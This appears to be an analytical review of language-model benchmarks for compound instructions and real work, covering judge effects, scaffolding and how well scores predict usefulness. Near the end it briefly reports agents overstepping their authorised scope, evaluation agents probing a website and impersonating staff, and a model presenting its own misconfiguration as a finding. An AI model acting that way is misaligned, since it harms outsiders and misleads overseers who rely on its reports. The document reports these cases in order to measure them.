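| Model | Reasoning | Verifiable split | Rubric split |
|---|---|---|---|
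| Gemini 3.1 Pro | On | 48.4% | 72.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | On | 36.2% | 70.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | On | 31.5% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | Off | 28.8% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Off | 27.5% | 65.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | On | 26.2% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Off | 22.2% | 63.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | Off | 11.9% | 55.4% |

No model leads on both splits, although the two rankings agree closely (a rank correlation of 0.92). Claude Opus 4.6's lead on the rubric split calls for some caution because the model wrote those tasks and their criteria, its replies were used to choose which tasks to keep, and it was one of the three judges. With GPT-5.5 as the only judge, Claude's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro shrinks to 1.6 points, which could be chance.

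The ranking on the verifiable split also depends on which models ran with reasoning on. Xu and colleagues turned it on for the commercial models and off for nearly all the open ones. When they turned it on for Qwen3.5 27B, its score rose from 22.3% to 37.6%, about level with Gemini 3.5 Flash and above Claude Opus 4.6. By comparison, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 scored only about 7 points higher than the 4-billion-parameter one. But reasoning also lengthened replies from about 700 tokens to more than 5,000.

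Seven open models also have IFBench scores, whose rank correlation with ComplexIF's strict joint measure is 0.82. The models that changed places had IFBench scores within sampling error of each other. IFBench would be expected to predict the order well, since it supplied ComplexIF's constraints, but it is a poor guide to the scores themselves. Each model's ComplexIF score was only 46% to 67% of its IFBench score. Extra constraints don't explain the whole gap, because even on ComplexIF tasks with a single constraint, the seven models averaged 9 or 10 points lower than on IFBench. The conversational setting may contribute, and so may the mix of constraints, because Xu and colleagues capped the common types to give rare ones more weight.

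### Why three constraints leave a third of the score

Most models keep about a third of their single-constraint pass rate at three constraints, more than the product rule predicts. The last column gives the share predicted by the rule, which is the square of the single-constraint rate.

| Model | One constraint | Three constraints | Share kept | Share kept under the product rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
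| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.3% | 31.6% | 53% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | 15.3% | 38% | 17% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 30.2% | 11.2% | 37% | 9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 16.4% | 4.2% | 26% | 3% |

Xu and colleagues attribute the excess to tasks that make all their constraints hard to meet, so that failures occur together. There is good evidence for this. Of the 1,168 tasks they analysed individually, 36% were solved by no model and 4% by every model.

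The solvability filter probably contributes as well. If q is the chance that one reply from the generating model meets every constraint, a task survives with probability

$$1 - (1 - q)^8$$

A constraint that the generator meets 20% of the time passes the filter 83% of the time on its own, but three independent constraints of that difficulty pass together only 6% of the time. When the generator meets each constraint 60% of the time, a single constraint passes over 99% of the time and three together pass 86% of the time. The filter therefore leaves many hard constraints in the single-constraint tasks but removes most of them from the three-constraint tasks.

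The published pass rates fit this account. The constraint-level rate, averaged over the 14 models, is 33% with one constraint, 40% with two and 38% with three. A second constraint should not make the first one easier, so the tasks with more constraints must contain easier constraints. The weakest models benefit most. Qwen3 32B's constraint-level rate rises from 16% with one constraint to 27% with three, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's goes from 59% to 61%. This would help keep the share similar across models of very different strength.

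Xu and colleagues conclude from the flat constraint-level rate that adding constraints does not make each one harder to meet. The data can't support that conclusion, because a selection of easier constraints could hide a real load effect. Removing constraints one at a time from the same conversation would test the conclusion properly. Until someone does, "a third" describes these filtered tasks and is not a reliable forecast for unfiltered requests.

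### Whether models forget as a conversation grows

ComplexIF shows no effect of conversation length between four and ten turns. The estimated change in the share of models solving a task is +0.53 points per turn (standard error 0.46), so a fall of more than about 2 points over the whole range is unlikely. Models also met constraints from the opening message as often as those given just before the final reply.

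In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) found the opposite over 50 turns. They extracted 1,446 constraints from real chatbot conversations from 2023, such as "All responses must be snarky" and "Don't use any pronouns". They then took 200 invented character profiles from Persona Hub, an existing collection, and had a language model write 50 everyday questions that each character might ask. An LLM judge checked every reply against all the constraints in force. The table shows the average fall in accuracy across 11 models from the first turn to the last.

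| Constraints | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| One, set at the start | 26% |
| Three, set at the start | 38% |
| One at the start, two more added later | 63% |
| Random additions and replacements | 27% |

The 63% is partly due to compounding, because the first turn has one constraint and the last has three. However, accuracy with all three in force was lower than when the user set all three at the start, so adding constraints gradually seems to lower accuracy further. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best of the 11 models, lost 25% with three constraints from the start and 40% when they were added gradually.

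When a conversation outgrew a model's context window, Canaverde and colleagues dropped the oldest messages, so in some conversations the model may no longer have been able to see the constraint. The condition in which they replaced the constraint every five or ten turns is a better test of forgetting, because the current constraint was never far back. Accuracy returned to its first-turn level at each replacement, even late in the conversation, and then fell again. Models can therefore still follow a new instruction in a long conversation, but they comply less as more turns pass after it.

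Xu and colleagues' suggestion that 50-turn conversations behave differently from short ones can't fully explain why the two studies differ. Accuracy rises at each replacement, which means that compliance had already slipped within five or ten turns. ComplexIF also uses earlier replies written by a strong model, and in the published example those replies follow the rules, so the model under test sees examples of compliance. In *SEQUOR*, each model sees its own earlier replies, and one lapse may become a precedent for the next. *SEQUOR* also moves to a new question at every turn, while a ComplexIF conversation keeps developing one task.

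The difference in history seems the most likely cause, but nobody has tested it. One test would be to give the *SEQUOR* models a history written by a model that always complied. Someone who revises the savings-account email over many messages would be wise to repeat the important constraints, particularly after the model has broken one.

### Requests written by experts

People wrote both the prompts in AdvancedIF and the criteria for judging the replies. He et al., most of them at Meta, collected 1,645 conversations of three kinds and counted a reply as correct only if it met every criterion.

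| Kind of request | Average criteria | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One message with six or more instructions | 7.4 | 86.9% | 83.4% | 75.9% |
| Instructions carried over from earlier turns | 6.1 | 73.9% | 73.3% | 61.8% |
| Rules in a system prompt | 9.8 | 72.8% | 67.3% | 53.8% |

GPT-5 averaged 77.9% here, compared with the 95.9% that Dong and colleagues measured on IFEval. Most of the gap arises because a response must meet every criterion to pass, so small failure rates compound. If failures are independent and every request has the average number of criteria, GPT-5 met about 98% of individual criteria in single messages, 97% with system prompts and 95% with instructions from earlier turns. By this estimate, instructions from earlier turns are the hardest per criterion, although GPT-5 met all the criteria least often with system prompts.

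The writers kept a prompt only if a model's final reply to it had broken an instruction. This makes the test harder than a random sample of what people ask, so the scores don't measure success rates on ordinary requests. More reasoning raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 60.9% to 68.4% but barely changed Gemini 3 Pro's.

Surge AI, the data company that supplied the writers for AdvancedIF, thinks frontier models have largely mastered that benchmark's simple, independent constraints. AdvancedIF's successor, ComplexConstraints, has 75 requests from people such as line producers, teachers and restaurant managers, with 1,559 criteria in total. Its constraints depend on one another. In one request, a restaurant owner needs a weekly staff schedule that covers both languages spoken on the floor and in the kitchen, adds staff when someone is in training and respects each person's days off. Some requirements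 are implicit. For example, a competent manager would not assign pork preparation to an employee whose religion forbids it.

The top models score below 40%. This appears to be the share of requests on which a model met every criterion, since even a 4-billion-parameter model met 57.9% of individual criteria on similar requests. Each request has about 21 criteria, so a model could meet 96% of them and still score 40%. With only 75 requests, the score is also uncertain by about 11 points either way. And a bad schedule may show that the model failed to solve a hard planning problem rather than ignored an instruction.

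Surge AI found some evidence that the skill is general. It trained Qwen3-4B on 1,000 similar examples, and the model's AdvancedIF score rose from 28.2% to 36.6%. On MultiChallenge, a test of longer conversations, its score for retaining instructions rose from 23.6% to 45.7%, although the training examples had only one turn. In Goldstein and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, training on IFTrain's checkable constraints did not improve AdvancedIF scores. Surge AI sells such data and helped make AdvancedIF, so a replication on other developers' tests would be more convincing.

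### System prompts that run to thousands of words

An agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools such as web search, usually works under a long system prompt. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) draws on the system prompts of 50 agents, 40 from public code repositories and 10 from industry. GPT-4o drafted user queries for these prompts, and annotators rewrote the queries. The resulting 707 instructions average 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints, while IFEval's prompts average about 40 words.

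No model met every constraint in more than 27.2% of instructions, and for instructions longer than 6,000 words that rate was close to zero. The highest rate for individual constraints was 59.8%. In most cases, models met only 35% to 41% of conditional constraints, such as a formatting rule that applies only if the reply contains code. They met about 43% of constraints on tool use, and usually more than 80% of requirements that the prompt conveyed through an example.

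Raising 59.8% to the power of 11.9 would give a joint rate of 0.2%, so the product rule fails here if one uses the averages. The instructions vary widely in length and difficulty, and Qi and colleagues left out conditional constraints whose condition did not arise, so many replies had to meet far fewer than 11.9 constraints.

These results cover older models, such as o1-mini and GPT-4o. *SEIF* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) reports newer constraint-level scores alongside IFEval's loose prompt-level score.

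| Model | IFEval | AgentIF |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.1 | 66.1 |
| VERIF-8B | 87.1 | 56.6 |
| GPT-4o | 84.8 | 58.5 |
| SPAR-8B-DPO | 82.4 | 53.6 |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.7 | 57.4 |

Across the 14 models that Ren and colleagues list before their own training, the rank correlation between IFEval and AgentIF scores is about 0.89. The two largest mismatches are VERIF-8B and SPAR-8B-DPO, small models trained specifically to follow instructions. Each ranks four places higher on IFEval than on AgentIF. This fits the evidence that narrow training raises IFEval scores more than it improves instruction following in general.

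On AgentIF, Claude Opus 4.7 scores less than 8 points above GPT-4o, a far weaker model, and an 8-billion-parameter model reached 62.6 after Ren and colleagues trained it. Either recent progress has barely helped models meet these constraints, or a fair number of the constraints are impossible to meet or wrongly graded. Manually checking the constraints that Claude Opus 4.7 failed would settle this fairly quickly.

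### A test made from a company's own traffic

The Russian company T-Tech runs language models for more than 200 internal applications. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) reports that annotators sorted 2,500 of the models' replies by their main failure. In 38% of the replies, the main failure was breaking an instruction, and more than half of those replies broke an instruction about format.

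The company then built its own version of IFEval. A language model extracted constraints from logged prompts and wrote a program to check each one, and automatic tests discarded unreliable checkers. About a third of the sampled prompts remained, giving 1,000 prompts with about 1,800 constraints. The number of constraints per prompt is only slightly higher than in IFEval, but the constraints differ in kind. IFEval's JSON constraint requires little more than valid JSON. T-Tech's applications specify which keys the JSON must contain and the type, range of values, length and language of each field. A single constraint of this kind can combine several requirements.

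| Model | Russian IFEval | In-house test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 0.803 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 0.774 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 0.770 | 0.67 |
| T-Pro-2.0, reasoning on | 0.687 | 0.63 |
| T-Pro-2.0, reasoning off | 0.693 | 0.54 |

On the Russian version of IFEval, switching off reasoning makes no difference to either model that can be run both ways. On the company's own prompts, it lowers their scores by 12 and 9 points, too much to be due to chance with 1,000 prompts. Across the seven models and settings that Tsymboi and colleagues tested, the rankings from the two tests correlate at about 0.85. IFEval would have identified the better models, but the company would have wrongly concluded from it that it could turn off reasoning, which is slow and expensive, without reducing compliance.

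### How closely the tests resemble actual use

| Test | Taken from real use or written by people | Artificial |
|---|---|---|
| ComplexIF, verifiable split | Topics of existing requests | Simulated user, IFBench constraints, another model's replies |
| SEQUOR | Constraints from real chats | Invented users, constraints assigned at random |
| AdvancedIF | Prompts and criteria | Only prompts that a model had failed |
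| ComplexConstraints | Prompts from people who do the work | Chosen to be difficult |
| AgentIF | System prompts of 50 agents | User queries drafted by GPT-4o |
| T-Tech's test | Prompts and constraints from its own logs | Only the third of prompts that survived the filters |

ComplexIF's verifiable split least resembles ordinary work, since it includes constraints few people need, such as starting every sentence with the last word of the previous one. T-Tech's test is the closest to ordinary work, but it represents only one company's requests and probably omits constraints, such as tone, where a program couldn't check them. A bank that wants to automate the savings-account email would benefit more from building its own test with T-Tech's method than from relying on T-Tech's results.

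### What changes with the judge

Tone, persona and similar requirements need an LLM judge, and the choice of judge affects the score. Xu and colleagues had three judges mark the same replies on ComplexIF's rubric split. The average joint pass rate was 68.1% with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, 64.3% with GPT-OSS 120B and 61.2% with GPT-5.5. Each model's highest and lowest scores from the three judges differed by 5.0 to 8.7 points.

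The judges disagreed on only 5% to 7% of the individual criteria they marked, but joint scoring magnifies such differences, just as it magnifies small differences between models. With an average of 6.8 criteria per task, a judge that failed one more criterion in a hundred would lower a joint pass rate of 68% to about 64%. Much of the agreement on single criteria could also occur by chance. Because about 90% of criteria pass under any judge, two judges would agree on 85% by chance alone. Agreement corrected for chance is 0.53 to 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

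The three judges rank the 14 models in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of at least 0.97. But the models' scores range from 53% to 77%, and closely matched models change places. Claude Opus 4.6 ranks Claude Sonnet 4.6 above both Gemini models, while the other two judges rank it below them. Xu and colleagues found no clear sign that GPT-OSS 120B favored itself, but they did not report the same check for Claude Opus 4.6, which was also both a judge and one of the models tested.

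AdvancedIF uses o3-mini as its judge, AgentIF uses GPT-4o and *SEQUOR* uses GPT-OSS 120B, so their absolute scores are not comparable. When Canaverde and colleagues tested their judge on replies written to obey a constraint, it accepted only 88% of them. If those errors are independent, a model that always obeyed three constraints would be marked as obeying all three only about 69% of the time. Some of the rejected replies may have broken the constraint, since the researchers inspected only a sample. A constant error rate would lower scores at every turn but would not cause the decline over 50 turns.

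Fitting a judge's method to the task can improve its judgments. On a separate test of general quality, T-Tech's first judge compared pairs of replies the same way for every request, and its chance-corrected agreement with human experts was 0.62. Agreement rose to 0.85 after the company had the judge mark classification and extraction against reference answers and use a checklist for summaries and other writing.

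## Headline scores and reliability on real work

Someone who buys a model to write research memos or programs wants to know how often the result will be good enough to use, which depends on more than whether the model follows compound instructions. A memo can meet every stated requirement and still be built on a misleading chart, and a program can pass its tests and still be unfit to add to a project.

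### A tie on the index and a gap at work

The research group Epoch AI publishes both a headline score and a test of real work. The headline score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines results from many benchmarks on one scale. Epoch estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so it can compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, by Epoch's estimate.

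*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. Epoch graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of the index, but on these tasks Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and Astra 65%. No model met the full standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

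Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October round of the test that gave slightly older models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee gets. It made one attempt at each task, without human help.

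In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) score work by the share of items it meets on a grading list, so the average score of 65% is a constraint-level pass rate. They explain that 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over. The joint pass rate was zero, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

| Model | Round | Epoch Capabilities Index | Average on work tasks |
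|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October | 166 | 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 169 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 174 | 82% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | About 174 | 65% |

Between the two rounds, OpenAI's model gained about 5 points on the index but did not improve on the work tasks, while Anthropic's gained 8 points on the index and 17 on the work tasks. This comparison assumes that Epoch used the same tasks in both rounds and graded them equally strictly. Epoch also changed the index's statistical method in early November, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

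Even within one round, the 17-point gap is uncertain because it comes from only 11 tasks. It is significant at the 95% level only if the standard deviation of the gap across tasks is below about 25 points, and tasks as different as drawing a chart and planning an experiment could easily produce a wider spread. The gap is still decent evidence that the index misses something, though it is a poor estimate of how much.

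No model passed any task, but Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. If Epoch drops tasks once models can do them, the joint pass rate will stay near zero however much models improve.

A single index score also hides differences between kinds of work. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1. (Epoch's October figures for both are 2 or 3 points higher.) On the software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable leads Astra by 167 to 164. A company that wants a model for programming would do better to look at the software engineering scores.

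### Other tests of work

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, reached a different ranking nine days after Hong's report. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks, although they found it bad at software engineering. The tasks come from 11 fields in which they expect the best models to be most valuable, including chip design, finance and law. They deliberately left out other fields, such as government and real estate. Epoch's tasks come from a single research organisation. Each ranking could be right for its own mix of work, in which case neither would reliably show how the models rank on a different mix.

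Benchmarks based on real work can lose their value in the same way as other benchmarks. OpenAI's GDPval consists of tasks from 44 occupations. Mercor, which supplies expert-made data to AI developers, wrote similar tasks and kept them private.

| Model | GDPval, public tasks | Mercor's private extension |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |
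| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |

Fable 5 has the lowest public score and the highest private one. Training on the public tasks, or very similar ones, could explain this, but Mercor's private tasks may also be harder or suit Fable 5 better. The other four models are within 1.5 points of each other on the public tasks, so their ranking on those tasks means little. Mercor also has a commercial interest in showing that public tests are inadequate.

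Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) gives a more general reason for the mismatch. Developers want benchmarks they can run often and grade automatically, so they choose tasks with clear instructions and a definite end, both of which real work often lacks.

### Right on average and right every time

A model can get nearly every easy question right and still be unreliable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

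The first figure measures average accuracy and the second consistency. If a model answers question i correctly with probability p, and its tries are independent, then over N questions and m tries

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i, \qquad \text{consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i^{\,m}$$

Suppose two models each have 97% accuracy. The first is always right on 97 questions in a hundred and always wrong on the other three. The second has a 97% chance of being right each time it answers any question. Over five tries, the first model's consistency, meaning the share of questions it gets right every time, is still 97%, while the second's is 86%.

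This difference matters to anyone who tries a prompt once and then relies on it. One trial is enough to show whether the prompt works with the first model. The second model will probably pass the trial and then fail about 30 times in the next thousand uses. Dong and colleagues measured the same property for instructions with reliable@10, which they applied to reworded IFEval prompts.

The 86% probably overstates how often models fail on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the errors, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. A company that sends its model only text should therefore see a lower failure rate.

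### The model and the software around it

A model at work usually runs inside an agent set-up, also called a scaffold or harness. This is the program that gives the model its tools and instructions, stores its notes and decides when it may try again. A benchmark score for an agent is a score for the pair. One way to write the score of model m in set-up s is

$$\text{score}_{ms} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_s + \gamma_{ms}$$

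where μ is the overall average, α is the model's effect, β is the set-up's effect, and γ is whatever is particular to that pair. A large β changes everyone's score but leaves the ranking alone. A large γ can change the ranking, and then a buyer has to test the combination they intend to use. Estimating γ requires running every model in every set-up, several times.

*ShellBench* (2026) tested models on 100 everyday tasks with five agent set-ups, for a total of 53,100 runs. The best model scored 62.5%. Having so many runs greatly reduces the effect of luck within each task, but with only 100 tasks, the score could still be off by 9 or 10 points either way as an estimate for everyday work in general.

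A test's set-up can affect a score by more than the difference between two leading models. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from the makers of ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made of interactive puzzles. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard one. In another review, Mowshowitz gives 79% for Fable 5.2 in the standard set-up. Astra's higher score is 21 points above Fable's, but when both models use the standard set-up, Fable leads by about 9 points.

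Whether a test is saturated can depend on the set-up. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement described ARC-AGI-3 as saturated because the earlier Astra had scored 99.9%. The newer model scored 70.3% in the standard set-up, so it still has plenty of room to improve there.

It is hard to tell how much of the progress on the Remote Labor Index comes from better models alone. The index consists of real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web apps. People compare each result with the work of a paid professional, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. The best agent's rate was 2.5% at first. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a best rate of 15.8%, by Claude Fable 5, but the newer models also had stronger scaffolding. Running an older model in the new scaffolding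 would show how much of the rise came from the models and how much from the scaffolding.

Ordinary benchmarks have a milder form of this problem. Epoch AI's average score over 16 runs of a model on one benchmark differed from other testers' scores, and Epoch attributed the difference to evaluation settings. It notes that testers often don't report which prompt they used or how much randomness they allowed in the model's answers.

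### From passing tests to merging code

SWE-bench Verified uses unit tests, as HumanEval does, but its tasks are closer to real work. The model receives an existing project's code and a bug report, then changes the code to fix the bug. Tests based on the original human fix check whether the change works.

In February 2026, OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. These faults make each other worse, so the score partly measures memorization. For example, if a test calls a function by a name that isn't in the bug report, a model that works out its own fix will probably choose another name and fail, while a model that has memorized the original fix will pass.

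In July, OpenAI withdrew its endorsement of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor, after finding problems in nearly a third of the tasks, The Rundown AI reported. Claude Fable 5 had scored 80.3% on it, according to TokenFeed. If only about two-thirds of the tasks were sound, Fable 5 must have passed at least a third of the faulty ones. Part of its score is therefore hard to interpret, because some of those tasks may have had tests that were too lenient, or the model may have recognised the original solution.

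Passing fair tests would still not be enough for most projects. The maintainers, who decide what goes into the code, can reject a working change because it touches unrelated files, ignores the project's conventions or is hard to read. In effect, they apply a compound instruction, much of it unwritten. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades changes on whether a maintainer would accept them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in Anthropic's own comparison.

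On the first version of FrontierCode, Fable 5 scored 29.3%, 51 points below its SWE-Bench Pro score. Part of the gap may come from the tasks rather than maintainers' standards, because the two benchmarks contain different tasks and FrontierCode's may be harder to solve at all. For a cleaner comparison, researchers could ask maintainers which changes that pass their own projects' unit tests they would merge. The share rejected would measure how much unit tests overstate usable code.

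### Instructions about how to work

Some instructions tell a model how to do a task, but the result doesn't show whether the model followed them. Following such instructions is called process compliance, the subject of *The Compliance Gap* (2026). For example, a bank might tell a model to check the interest rate against the bank's current price list before writing an email about a savings account. If the model skips the check but happens to give the right rate, the email looks the same as if it had checked.

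A tester who reads only the emails would need a great many to tell whether the model is checking the figures. Suppose that 99.5% of emails have the right figures when the model checks them and 98% when it doesn't. The difference would become statistically significant after about 420 emails of each kind. A complete log of the model's actions would show whether it checked the figures for each email. IFEval's programs check only the final text, so a model could get a perfect score while ignoring every instruction about how to do the work.

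Limits on what an agent may access or change are also process instructions. OpenAI tested whether models go beyond the intended scope when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Zero is a good result, but the strength of the evidence depends on the number of trials. For example, zero violations in 100 independent trials would still be compatible with a true rate of up to 3%.

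Such violations can affect outsiders who never see the agent's final answer. Epoch AI reported three incidents in October 2026 in which agents from an outside safety evaluation probed its website for weaknesses and impersonated staff. The agents did not reach any private data.

### Dropped instructions and poor judgement

A model can follow its instructions and still do the work badly. In Hong's research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A list of constraints would not normally include checking whether the model's own settings caused a result.

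Other failures are closer to not following an instruction. Scale AI reviewed hundreds of failed submissions from the early Remote Labor Index tests and found that 45.6% had quality problems that a client would not accept, while 35.7% included incomplete or malformed deliverables, such as shortened videos, missing source files or empty folders. Leaving out source files that a client asked for is clearly non-compliance. The agents in those tests were much weaker than current ones, so the proportions may have changed a great deal.

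Current models seem to fail less often in such obvious ways. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, finds that Fable 5.2 still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but that simple errors and invented facts are no longer the main reason. Mowshowitz considers GPT-6.2 Astra extremely intelligent but poor at working out what the user wanted, and reports mostly negative user feedback. These are experienced users' impressions, not measurements, and annoyed users may be more likely to comment. Still, they fit Astra's weak result on Epoch's tasks better than OpenAI's claim in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the models set a new standard for professional work.

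Inferring what a user wants is partly a matter of judgement and partly one of compliance. A good employee given the savings-account request would leave out a joke about bank failures, even though no instruction rules it out. If most failures of frontier models now come from missing such unstated requirements, even an excellent test of explicit compound instructions would predict only part of a model's performance at work.

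### Checks, retries and human review

Companies rarely use a model's first output as is. They can run programs that reject invalid replies, allow retries (which help less than they would if each attempt were independent) and have a person review the result. A model that fails often can therefore still be useful, and a low score on a one-attempt test understates what a well-designed system can do.

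Whether review is worth the trouble depends on how long it takes. Let h be the time a person needs to do the job alone, c the time needed to check the model's version, and p the share of versions that are acceptable. If the person discards every unacceptable version and starts again, using the model saves time on average when

$$c + (1-p)\,h < h, \qquad \text{that is, when } \frac{c}{h} < p$$

Fable 5 scored 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index. At that success rate, giving it a project saves time on average only if checking the result takes less than about a sixth of the time a person would need to do the project. This estimate leaves out the cost of running the model. Checking could take longer and still save time where a person can quickly repair a flawed version.

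Fixing a model's work isn't always quick. In February, the researcher Anson Ho asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article for Epoch's newsletter and gave it around forty comments over two rounds. The article still had so many small errors that Ho preferred to rewrite it from scratch. Checking a chart takes much less time, which may be why Epoch has partly automated that step with a model that succeeds most of the time. Hong and colleagues expect people to hand over tasks as models reach 100% of the standard, but their chart example suggests that people will use models well before then where errors are easy to spot.

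Having a model review its own work is risky. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. Programs can catch a missing file or an overlong email, but a person has to judge the rest.

### What the scores do track

None of this makes headline scores useless. For three models, scores on SWE-Bench Pro and the Remote Labor Index are both available.

| Model | SWE-Bench Pro | Remote Labor Index |
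|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.3% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.2% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.6% | 6.3% |

The three models rank in the same order on both tests, although one is about repairing code and the other mostly about different kinds of freelance work. The orders would match by chance one time in six, so this is only weak evidence, but it agrees with the broad correlations between benchmarks. In a report listed on Longterm Wiki, Brand and Burnham of Epoch AI expect progress on tests based on economically valuable work to go along with usefulness, but they consider the tasks too self-contained to show that AI can automate a whole job.

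A model's headline score can be much higher than its success rate on real work. Fable 5's score of 80.3% is about five times the rate at which it completes freelance projects.

### No random sample of deployments

None of these studies samples actual deployments at random. Epoch chose tasks from its own work, SemiAnalysis chose fields where it expects the most value, and Kelly and colleagues started from questions that models had failed. Tsymboi and colleagues came closer with a filtered sample of one company's prompts. Users also learn which jobs a model does well and stop giving it the others, so success in deployment could be much higher than on any of these tests.

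A company with enough traffic could measure this itself by randomly assigning incoming jobs to two or more models and asking the people who use the results whether they accepted, repaired or discarded each one. At an acceptance rate near 50%, a 17-point difference between two models becomes statistically significant with about 70 jobs per model, and a 10-point difference with about 200. Testing whether headline scores predict acceptance, rather than which of two models is better, would require many more models, including some with nearly equal scores.
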